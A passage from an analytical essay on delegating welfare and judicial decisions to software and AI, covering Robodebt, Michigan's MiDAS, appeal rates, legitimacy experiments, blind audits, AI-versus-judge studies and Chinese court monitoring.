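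A checkable justification is useful even when the causal account fails. If the letter cites a limit that parliament repealed, the claimant can win by quoting the current statute, and the tribunal does not need to know what happened inside the model. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, would require more. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a case-specific justification and can defend it. Like Ebrahimi Afrouzi, he thinks that correlations cannot supply such a justification.

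This is too strict for an income limit, which the legislature has already justified, but it makes more sense where the law is vague. If a letter says that a claimant lacked "good cause" for missing an appointment, she will want to ask why a broken-down bus does not count, and someone has to be able to answer her.

Even a perfect justification for one decision cannot reveal bias across cases. Suppose 300 people in group A and 300 in group B each forget to attach a payslip, and the law lets the agency either refuse their claims or overlook the omission. The system refuses 100 people in group A and 200 in group B. Each refusal letter correctly states that a payslip was missing and that the law permits a refusal. A claimant who checks her letter will find nothing wrong with it, even though people in group B were twice as likely to be refused.

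An agency can test whether nationality affected a decision by running the same file again with only the claimant's nationality changed. A human judge can't be tested this way because she would remember the first hearing. If the result changes, the agency has evidence of discrimination that does not depend on the model's explanation. If it stays the same, the model may still be using the claimant's postcode as a proxy for nationality. The claimant usually cannot run this test herself, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not entitle her to the figures for other people.

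### Robodebt

Tribunals with full power to decide cases afresh ruled against Australia's Robodebt scheme early on, but it continued for more than two years afterwards. The scheme did not involve AI, and its central calculation was simple division.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office held annual earnings figures, so from 2015 the welfare department spread each person's total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This method, called income averaging, is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

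The table shows a person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed a benefit. Under its simplified rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income according to averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
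| Benefit due on real income | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing. Averaging makes it look as if she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. The department often added a 10% recovery fee.

Officials had previously used such mismatches as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the records, the system used the average. In late 2016, the department went from about 20,000 of these checks a year to about 20,000 a week. The early letters did not explain averaging and left out the number of the helpline for the checks.

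When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from around 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid this money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the department could not establish a debt by averaging earnings and had to prove what the person had earned in each fortnight. He made several similar rulings later that year, and other members also set debts aside. The department accepted the rulings for the people concerned but kept sending letters to other people.

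It could do this because the tribunal's first level heard welfare cases in private and did not publish its rulings, so the next person with the same problem could not cite them. The department did not appeal Carney's decisions. If it had, the second level would have heard the case in public and might have published a ruling against averaging. The government let Carney's appointment lapse, and he did not serve on the tribunal after 2017.

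The courts reached the question late for a similar reason. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in early 2019, and the department then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge with nothing to decide. Deanna Amato's case succeeded that November, when the government conceded it had no valid basis for her debt. By then, the Solicitor-General had advised the government that averaging was unlawful, and the department had stopped relying on averaging alone.

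The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Its witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that it would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. The commission found that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had apparently changed. He rejected the finding.

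Several of the commission's 57 recommendations concern what happens after a successful appeal. It recommended that the tribunal publish first-level rulings that reach significant legal conclusions, and that the department have a system for bringing such rulings to its head's attention. It also recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

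An appeal corrects one decision, but it leads to correction of the system only if someone is obliged to check whether the same error affected other people. A legislature could require an agency that loses on a point of law either to appeal publicly within a fixed time or to apply the ruling to every similar case. With rule-based software, the agency can search its records for those cases, as was possible with every debt calculated by averaging. The search is harder with a language model because its errors are scattered.

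### Who appeals

Feedback from appeals is also incomplete because most people never appeal. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run a public health programme. It found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed fewer than one in ten refusals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate would be lower among those who did not. But if even 20% of the unappealed refusals were wrong, appeals would have missed nearly twice as many wrong refusals as they corrected.

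The pattern is similar in Britain. Claimants appeal fewer than one in ten initial decisions on Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit, but they have won most of the appeals that tribunals heard. Human assessors take part in these decisions, so low appeal rates are not specific to automation.

Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday interviewed homeless people in England who had not asked for a review after councils refused to house them. In *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), they report that some did not know they could, some were exhausted, and some doubted that the council would judge itself honestly. Others thought officials were simply applying fixed rules, so asking again seemed pointless. Automation could easily strengthen this belief, since a computer's decision seems even less open to argument.

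People who appeal are not typical of everyone subject to the system's decisions. American local governments commonly use statistical models to value homes for property tax. In *The Assessment Gap* (2022), Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard found that in Cook County, which includes Chicago, Black and Hispanic homeowners were less likely to appeal their valuations, less likely to win, and received smaller reductions when they won. If the county had retrained its model on valuations corrected by appeal, the model would have learned mainly from errors that white homeowners noticed. An agency can look for errors that appeals miss by auditing uncontested decisions.

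### Experiments on perceived legitimacy

A procedure might also lose people's trust even if it corrects mistakes well. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested this with two experiments in the United States. Participants read about John Smith, who loses a claim for a $2,500 camera, is refused bail or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision-maker reached the result. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. The first experiment used all three cases with 1,710 participants, and the second used only the bail case with 5,086.

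| Change in the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Process that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

There is a modest gap between human and AI judges, and the first experiment found no evidence that it was larger in a case about a prison sentence than in one about a camera. In the second experiment, an AI judge with a hearing and an understandable process scored about the same as a human judge with neither. But these improvements raised human judges' scores by about as much, so the gap remained when both offered the same procedure.

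The hearing result is surprising because John spoke only to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. The Nation (2026) published a critic's argument that robot judges merely compute and so cannot make people feel that someone has listened. Chen and colleagues found that doubts about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap in the bail case and doubts about thoroughness for 27%, while John's opportunity to voice his arguments accounted for only 2%. This breakdown depends on strong statistical assumptions. Participants were also imagining somebody else's hearing, and a real defendant might feel differently about speaking to a computer.

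Giving reasons seems to help more than holding a hearing. Henning and Langenbach asked 4,250 people in Germany about decisions on a refugee's request to move, a place in daycare and admission to university. Some participants saw only the outcome. Others were also told that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", and some of these saw the general criteria as well. The remaining participants also learned either how the criteria applied to the person or what would have had to be different for another result. These individual reasons raised perceived fairness more for automated decisions than for human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two. But participants could not check whether the reasons were true, so invented ones might have worked equally well.

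The same problem affects human review. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure in which a human consults an algorithm's recommendation but keeps the final say. Across two experiments with 7,651 participants, this procedure eliminated the fairness gap even when the human barely looked at the case. They warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system seem legitimate. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an experiment with 264 participants, also found that people viewed joint human–AI decisions much like those of a human alone.

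Reactions vary by race and politics. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, the human reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A 2024 American study cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Both results would make sense if some people distrust human judges, but neither study establishes this.

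The type of dispute and the country matter too. Watamura asked Japanese participants about 46 legal disputes and found that they strongly preferred human judges for conflicts between people who have a relationship, as opposed to institutional and procedural matters. A nationally representative experiment in Kenya, reported by the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, found that people considered an AI clerk's influence on a judge no less legitimate than a human clerk's.

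These experiments help predict whether people will accept a system. They are poor evidence of democratic legitimacy because participants responded to a described hearing, reason or reviewer whether or not it could have changed the outcome. A court could therefore raise its ratings just by adding a signature.

### Empathy without a human decision

Cary Coglianese, who has argued that American delegation law allows government to use machine learning, thinks automated government will lack human empathy even if it becomes more accurate and fair. He proposes that courts develop a right to human empathy, which would require agencies to give people in serious cases someone who listens and helps. He does not want a right to a human decision, because humans are inconsistent and often unsympathetic. In one office of the US Social Security Administration, judges' approval rates for disability claims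 ranged from under 10% to over 90%.

American due process law does not currently require this. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. An accurate and cheap system does well on this test even if a claimant never speaks to anyone. Coglianese suggests that automation could free staff for such conversations, since American federal employees spend only about 2% of their time communicating with customers and other people outside their agencies. But an agency could cut those staff instead, so he looks to the law to encourage empathy.

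Listening is useful even when the decision is right, because a person who must leave her home may need help finding another. But a sympathetic official is of limited use if the decision is wrong and the official cannot change it. A person who received a Robodebt notice needed someone who could understand that she had been out of work for half the year, stop collection while the department checked, and report that the same calculation was probably wrong for thousands of others.

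## Periodic reassessment of what is delegated

Officials can ignore evidence that a calculation is wrong for thousands of people, as Australia's welfare department did when it kept using averaging after losing in the tribunal. Periodic reassessment makes this harder, because the people who run a system must justify it again by a set date. A full review cycle has four stages:

1. The legislature authorises software to decide a defined class of cases for a fixed period, such as four years, and sets the error rate it will tolerate.
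2. The agency monitors the system, and certain events force an early review.
3. About a year before the period ends, someone outside the agency examines the evidence and publishes a report.
4. The legislature renews the authorisation, narrows it, widens it or lets it end.

### Sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, a legal power lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters of a system that relies on that power need a majority to keep it. If the authorising statute is permanent, opponents of a harmful system need a majority to repeal it, and a busy parliament may never consider repeal.

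Legislators can still renew a power out of habit. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, and successive parliaments renewed or re-enacted it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. Renewal is especially hard to refuse when the agency no longer has staff who can do the delegated work. Bogiatzis-Gibbons writes in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that social work in Kentucky remained automated and deskilled after the state withdrew an error-prone fraud-detection system.

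The statute should also specify what happens to claims still pending on the expiry date. Otherwise people could wait months while the agency works out who may decide their claims.

Four years is a reasonable period for written rules, but a supplier may replace a language model several times in that time. A legislature could therefore authorise the task for four years but require the agency to approve each model version.

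### Events that force an early review

A change in the law should trigger a review before it takes effect. If parliament raises an income limit, a programmer can update rule-based software in a day. A model trained on ten years of decisions under the old limit has no single number to update, and it may go on refusing people who now qualify.

A new model version should also trigger a review, because it can amount to a new policy. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* compares how five AI systems advise someone who could break a contract for a more profitable deal and fully compensate the other party. In the baseline test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. These models date from 2025 and were giving advice rather than deciding cases, but an agency that changed suppliers could reverse many outcomes without any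 change in the statute.

An unchanged error rate does not rule this out. If the old and new versions each get 3% of cases wrong, but not the same ones, the new version would change the result for 6% of claimants. Staff should therefore examine every result that changes when the agency tests both versions on the same cases. Similarly, under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system from before April 2020 counts as new if a change to its scope or functionality could affect decisions.

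A rise in successful appeals is easy to measure, but small numbers fluctuate by chance. An agency that normally loses 20 appeals a month will lose between 12 and 28 in most months even if nothing has changed. If it set the alarm threshold at 34, it would get a false alarm only about once in 30 years. The alarm would still come late, since appeals take months, and it would miss errors that people do not contest.

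Drift is a change in a system's performance over time, caused by changes in the cases, the law or the system itself. For example, a benefits model might work well while most claimants have one employer and get worse as more of them combine several part-time jobs. An agency can notice the shift by comparing new claims with the ones it used for testing. To find out whether the decisions have got worse, people have to decide some of the cases again.

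### Review duties in Europe and Canada

*Article 112* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. The Commission must also carry out a wider evaluation by August 2, 2028, and every four years after that.

The Commission itself may change the list of high-risk uses. It can add a use only if the use falls in one of the eight areas the Act already covers, which include the administration of justice, and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection. Removal would free a system from the Act's duties for high-risk AI, so it would not reduce what is delegated to AI. Changing the list of prohibited practices requires new legislation.

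The European Commission's first annual review, *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on May 20, 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. It draws on consultations with member states and the public and on databases of AI incidents. Many member states saw no need to change the high-risk list, and seven confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that the high-risk rules did not apply yet, so there was almost no experience to assess. Those rules are now postponed to December 2027, so the next report will probably have little more evidence to draw on.

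The annual review also covers categories of use, not individual systems, so a court's drafting tool could perform badly for years without the Commission having to consider it.

Canada reviews both its rules on automated decision-making and the systems that departments use. An early version of its directive scheduled a review of the rules every six months, but officials completed three in the first four years rather than about eight. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists periodic review among the challenges, and the 2023 version of the directive schedules one every two years.

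The fourth review led to the revision of June 24, 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made systems and their effects more transparent, strengthened the accountability of senior officials and improved testing and monitoring. The questionnaire that departments fill in about each system also became more detailed.

For individual systems, the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to update this questionnaire "on a scheduled basis", including when a system's functionality or scope changes. The clause sets no interval, so a department could choose a very long one. Reviewers may also not be independent, because the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows outside vendors to act as reviewers, though it expects them to disclose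 conflicts of interest and recommends consulting affected groups about all but the lowest-impact systems.

The European and Canadian reviews have not, as far as is publicly known, ended the use of any system. Governments have usually withdrawn systems for other reasons. A Dutch court stopped the welfare-fraud system SyRI in 2020, and the British Home Office dropped an algorithm for sorting visa applications that year when it faced a legal challenge. Estonia's judges excluded payday loans after they noticed how many applications were arriving.

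The best counterexample is Amsterdam, which in 2023 ran a limited pilot of Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Developers had adjusted the model to reduce bias against people with a foreign background, but in the pilot it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead, and it did little better than caseworkers. The city ended the project, which was much easier because Smart Check had not yet become routine.

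### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect benefit fraud. It compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. It often spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt averaged annual income. People had ten days to answer a questionnaire, and the system could treat a failure to respond as fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds.

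The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants sued. Staff later re-examined the cases and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 findings in which a person had taken some part. In total, about 44,000 accusations were false. Human involvement may not account for all of the difference in error rates, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

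Michigan repaid about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. Its legislature also prohibited fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer.

An agency can discover an error rate of 85% with a small sample. If someone had decided 20 of the automated findings again at the end of 2013, about 17 would probably have turned out to be wrong.

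### Deciding a random sample again

In a blind audit, an agency draws cases at random from all those the system has decided, including approvals and uncontested refusals. Experienced staff then decide each case without seeing the system's answer, which might influence them.

Smaller error rates require larger samples. If the agency expects an error rate *p* and wants to estimate it to within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, it needs about this many cases:

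*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, where 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. For an error rate of 3% and a margin of one percentage point:

*n* = 3.84 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,120

An agency that makes a million decisions a year needs to audit only slightly more cases than one that makes 100,000. At 40 minutes per case, the audit would take one official about 107 seven-hour days, which is modest for a system that replaces a whole department's work.

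A group that forms 5% of the caseload would contribute only about 56 of the 1,120 cases. If auditors found two errors among them, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 12%. Including 1,120 members of the group in the general sample would mean deciding 22,400 cases, so drawing a separate sample from the group takes much less work. If the agency only wants to know whether the group fares much worse, 300 cases may be enough.

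The overall figure can easily hide such a gap. If the error rate is 9% for the group and 3% for everyone else, the overall rate is only 3.3%. When the agency combines the two samples, it has to weight each by its share of the caseload, because a simple average would give 6%.

Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose each case has two possible outcomes, the system gets 3% of cases wrong, and the auditors independently get 5% wrong. They will disagree with the system in about 7.7% of cases, or 86 of the 1,120. An agency that blamed the system for every disagreement would more than double the system's apparent error rate. A senior panel should decide these 86 cases, seeing both answers without being told which came from the system.

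The panel will not see the cases where the auditors and the system made the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are likely to be common when the file is wrong. If the heating-allowance claimant's file contains only the inflated income of €4,350, a careful auditor will refuse her too. For part of the sample, auditors therefore need to contact the claimant or obtain the original documents.

Repeated audits can also detect drift, but only if it is fairly large. Comparing two samples of 1,120 would detect a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5% about two times in three, but a rise from 3% to 4% only about one time in four. To catch small changes, an agency needs to use bigger samples or combine several years' results.

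### When competent judges disagree

An error rate makes sense only if cases have a right answer. The question of whether someone's income is above a limit usually has one, but two careful judges may disagree about whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing an appointment.

The agency can find out how often this happens by having three judges decide each sampled case independently. Suppose all three agree on 400 of 500 cases, and the system reaches a different result in 12 of those 400. Those 12 are probably errors, although reviewers should read the system's reasons in case all three judges overlooked something.

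In the other 100 cases the judges split two to one, so either result may be defensible, but reviewers can still look for a pattern. If the majority ruled for the claimant in 55 of these cases and the system did so in only 10, the system is resolving doubts against claimants. Even if each decision is lawful, together they amount to a policy that nobody with authority has adopted.

Software can also end a legal disagreement too early. If 60 of 100 judges would accept a broken-down bus as good cause, the next claimant has a reasonable chance, and an appeal court can eventually settle the question after hearing both sides. A system that always rejects this excuse treats claimants consistently, but it settles the question before an appeal court has heard the arguments. Such cases should go to humans until a court or the legislature decides the rule.

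### Evidence for widening a delegation

A low error rate in easy cases is weak evidence about harder ones, but an agency that wants to extend its software from undisputed debts to disputed ones will probably cite the software's good record.

A better test is shadow running, in which the software decides the new kind of case but officials also decide the same cases, and only their decisions take effect. A clean result can still mislead, because a system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of deciding 300 cases without one. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

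Reviewers should also ask how often judges disagree about the new cases and whether the agency could find and compensate the people affected if an error emerged later. Narrowing a delegation should be easier than widening it. For example, an agency head could suspend a system immediately, while only the legislature could extend it to new cases.

### AI models compared with federal judges

Some striking evidence for wider delegation comes from the experiments behind Posner's comparison of judges and AI models. *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (Spamann and Kloehn, 2016) reports an experiment in which 32 American federal judges spent 55 minutes on a real appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic.

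In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the judges. Precedent strongly affected the model but not the judges, who responded to sympathy instead. They tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide less like a law student and more like a judge, but none worked.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary dispute, taken from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In that experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A Wyoming court had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both parties lived.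 The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party was sympathetic, which made eight versions of the case.

The table shows how often each decision-maker chose the law that the researchers considered correct, as reported in Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*.

| Decision-maker | Legally correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
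| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The three OpenAI models' scores ranged from 50% for GPT-4.1 to 100% for GPT-5, so a reviewer's approval of "an OpenAI model" would have been almost meaningless. The 50% score may not mean that GPT-4.1 answered at random, because a model that always chose the law of the accident site would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota one.

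The experiment may exaggerate the judges' errors and make their 52% look worse than it is. A standard gives a judge some discretion, so a different choice in South Dakota is not necessarily a mistake. The French article *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes another problem, which Klerman and Spamann acknowledge. The rule and the standard also differ in content, so a judge who preferred one state's law would appear to follow one doctrine better than the other. In two of the eight versions, the judges did as well as GPT-5.

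In a passage of *Judge AI* quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, Posner and Saran write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They do not conclude that the models are better judges.

Posner's point that the models decide like law students counts against the models only if judges differ from students because they are more skilled. If judges go easier on a war-crimes defendant because he seems likeable, it is hard to call that expertise. The car-accident experiment also gives the argument little support. Sympathy had no measurable effect on the judges there, so it does not explain their departures from the law. Some departures may have been deliberate choices of the law that gave the better result, but others were probably mistakes.

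A better reason to distinguish consistency from good judging is that the researchers supplied the facts in the experiments and mostly asked questions to which they had an answer. A trial judge has to establish the facts, and sometimes has to notice that a rule made for ordinary cases would be absurd in this one. Models may be poorly prepared for this because they learn from published opinions and textbooks, which tend to present judges as simply applying the law. In the lecture that UChicago News reports, Posner called this the "official story". He also said that in a close case he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

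The results therefore support wider delegation where a legislature wants a fixed rule applied to settled facts, if the agency tests the exact model it will use. They are weak evidence for delegating decisions under a standard such as "good cause", because the experiments cannot show that a strict answer is correct.

### Who should review

Only the legislature can renew the legal power, but its members rarely have time to study an audit. Legislators often create an agency because they lack expertise themselves, as Caputo points out. A committee that holds one hearing every four years will depend heavily on the agency's own account.

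A judicial council, the body that runs the courts in many countries, understands the work and can protect judges from political pressure. In August 2026 an article in Lawfare proposed a testing environment controlled by the judiciary, because judges must now either avoid the newest models, try them through personal accounts or rely on whatever their legal-research supplier offers. But a council that has bought a tool to reduce a backlog has an interest in finding that the tool works.

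An independent auditor is better placed to run blind samples. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would also give a body outside the executive the power to stop or restrict a government AI system. He takes the idea from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese political thinker who proposed a separate branch of government to control officials. Taiwan partly adopted that proposal as its Control Yuan. Elsewhere, a legislature could appoint the body's board and allow the board's removal only for good cause. Auditors can measure how many eligible people a system refuses, but they have no special authority to decide how many such refusals are acceptable.

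That question suits a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence and make recommendations. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that an assembly draw up the first rules on AI and that a successor body meet at regular intervals to decide whether new technology justifies reopening them. He opposes a permanent assembly because it would compete with parliament. The German-speaking community of Belgium has had a similar arrangement for general policy since 2019. A standing council of citizens chooses topics for assemblies, and parliament has to respond to their recommendations.

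Assemblies have weaknesses too. Members might rely too much on the experts who brief them, so Bogiatzis-Gibbons would let them question experts who disagree. Drawing members only from the electoral roll would exclude asylum applicants and other non-citizens who are subject to some of the systems. Assemblies for particular fields could reserve places for the people most affected.

A legislature could divide reassessment between an auditor and an assembly. The auditor would publish a blind sample every year and suspend any system whose error rate exceeded the legal limit. Before each renewal, the assembly would consider the trade-offs, such as how many people a city should jail to prevent one missed court date, and the legislature would consider both reports before voting. For tools that judges use, the judicial council should hold the power to suspend, because an auditor appointed by politicians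 could otherwise pressure the courts.

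## Who holds control, and whether delegation can be reversed

Giving a judicial council the power to suspend judges' software keeps that power away from politicians, but someone still has to decide how the software should rule. Democracy requires elected bodies to make that decision, because they must govern any system that exercises public power, but judicial independence forbids them to influence how a court decides a case.

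Agencies hardly face this conflict, because a minister may instruct agency officials but not judges. Suppose software decides rent disputes and the government finds it too lenient towards tenants who pay late. Parliament may change the statute, openly and for future cases. But if a ministry adds a sentence to the software's instructions to take late payment more seriously, it tells every court in the country how to rule, without a vote and perhaps without anyone noticing. To get the same result from human judges, the ministry would have to pressure thousands of people, many of whom hold their posts until retirement.

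Since even a routine update to a language model can change its rulings, whoever approves updates also has some power over the courts.

### Winter's route to a weaker judiciary

The last part of *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* concerns a machine that matches or surpasses humans at everything judging requires. Winter fears that courts run by such a machine would lose their independence even if they decided well:

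1. Taking humans out of the courts weakens the courts' democratic legitimacy.
2. Legislatures use this weakness to justify more and more specific laws, which leave the machine little discretion.
3. Power moves from the courts to the legislature, and judicial independence suffers.

Voters might even welcome the change. If they blame the legislature for an unpopular ruling, because it wrote the law or chose the machine, even parties that strongly support judicial independence may give in and narrow the machine's discretion. Winter does not claim that this is certain.

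The first step is hard to test. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made by AI can keep the legitimacy of law made by humans. He separates this from "easy" problems such as accuracy and transparency, which people can at least imagine solving. If the hard problem has no solution, a better machine would not restore the courts' standing. But legislatures respond to what voters believe, and in the American experiments by Chen and colleagues, an AI judge's fairness rating was only about half a point lower than a human judge's on a seven-point scale, which seems a small loss to set off a transfer of power.

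The second step could happen without the first. Denmark's lawmakers already try to reduce discretion simply to save administrative costs. More specific laws don't always make courts less independent. A judge who applies a detailed tax table is as free from interference as one who applies a vague standard. Losing discretion is serious where it lets a court protect people whom the majority dislikes, for example when deciding whether prison conditions are inhuman.

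### Fewer people watching the law

Michaels (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Legal Change, and Separation of Powers*, fears the same result for a different reason. American federal judges, who hold office for life, are surrounded by a community of lawyers and others with strong incentives to follow the law closely. If machines replaced the judges, this community would shrink. Michaels thinks its knowledge may be a large part of what enables courts to check the other branches, since a president can more easily ignore a ruling if few people understand what it requires.

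Winter replies that people would pay less attention to extraordinary single cases, which are often politicised and teach society little. They could instead study the laws themselves and their overall effects, such as how many people a bail policy sends to jail. The legislature would then face closer scrutiny than it does now.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is evidence against this reply. Its scale was obvious, but tribunal members found the legal fault by examining individual debts. People who looked only at the totals might have thought the scheme was a successful savings programme.

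Michaels's argument is weaker for routine matters, because few lawyers build a career on undisputed payment orders. The legal community would shrink much more if machines decided contested cases, although many young lawyers learn their trade on small disputes.

Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, says that research on AI judges has concentrated on whether they can reproduce today's reasoning and outcomes, and has overlooked how people would change their behaviour towards the courts. For example, a landlord with 5,000 tenants, unlike a tenant with one case, could test different wordings on a similar model until one usually won.

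### Software that monitors judges in China

China's courts show how software can restrict judges without replacing them. But they are poor evidence of what would happen in a democracy, because Chinese judges were not independent before the courts adopted the software.

In China, AI may officially only assist judges. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbid AI to decide in a judge's place, however far the technology advances, and let users decline its help. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. But the same Opinions direct courts to support AI that warns of deviations in how judges apply the law, and they allow courts to use AI results as a reference when they supervise judges as well as when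 they decide cases.

As early as 2019, The Diplomat reported that some courts were developing an "abnormal judgment warning" for rulings that differed significantly from those in similar cases. Papagianneas (2023) argues in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* that China's digitised courts, known as "smart courts", are meant to strengthen the supervision of judges as well as improve services.

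*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on fieldwork. Judges must search for similar cases before they rule, and internal court authorities often define what counts as similar. If a draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, the system issues an alert, and the judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead. One provincial high court described this as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

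These judges still sign every ruling, so they formally control each case, but whoever defines which cases count as similar can steer outcomes without giving an order in any single case. Luo does not report how often judges change a draft after an alert, so the size of the effect is unknown.

*When Algorithms Meet Justice* (European Chinese Law Research Hub, 2026) reports that judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations Shanghai prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those they made without it. The recommendations may have improved, the judges may have deferred to them, or the prosecutors may have used the tool in easier cases. When prosecutors saw the software's figure first, they found it very hard to depart from.

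Chinese courts are adopting AI quickly. The Supreme People's Court wants AI fully embedded in the judicial process by 2030, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas*. Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) reports that Shenzhen's drafting system had assisted with more than 600,000 cases by June 2026, and that 23 courts were testing its functions before a national rollout. In Shenzhen the judge reaches a preliminary decision before the model drafts the reasons, so she keeps more discretion than she would if a system alerted her superiors. Liu Zhuang, a law professor who has studied the system, worries that well-written reasons could still reinforce a judge's initial bias, though he says there is not enough evidence yet.

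Outsiders see much less than the supervisors do. Yicai reports that courts published 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and about 11 million in 2025. Only court staff can search a national database that opened in January 2024.

Comparing rulings is useful because it can reveal that one judge evicts twice as many tenants as her colleagues do in similar cases. Its effect on judges' independence depends on who receives the comparison. A democracy that wanted this kind of software could send case alerts to the judge alone and publish only aggregate figures.

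### What the supplier controls

A government can also lose control to its software supplier. The supplier can change a model or withdraw an old version on its own schedule. It can also raise its price, and an agency with no staff left to do the work will pay almost anything below the cost of hiring and training new people. Trade secrets strengthen the supplier's position, because a court that does not know how its current system treats late payment, for example, cannot ask a competitor to reproduce that treatment.

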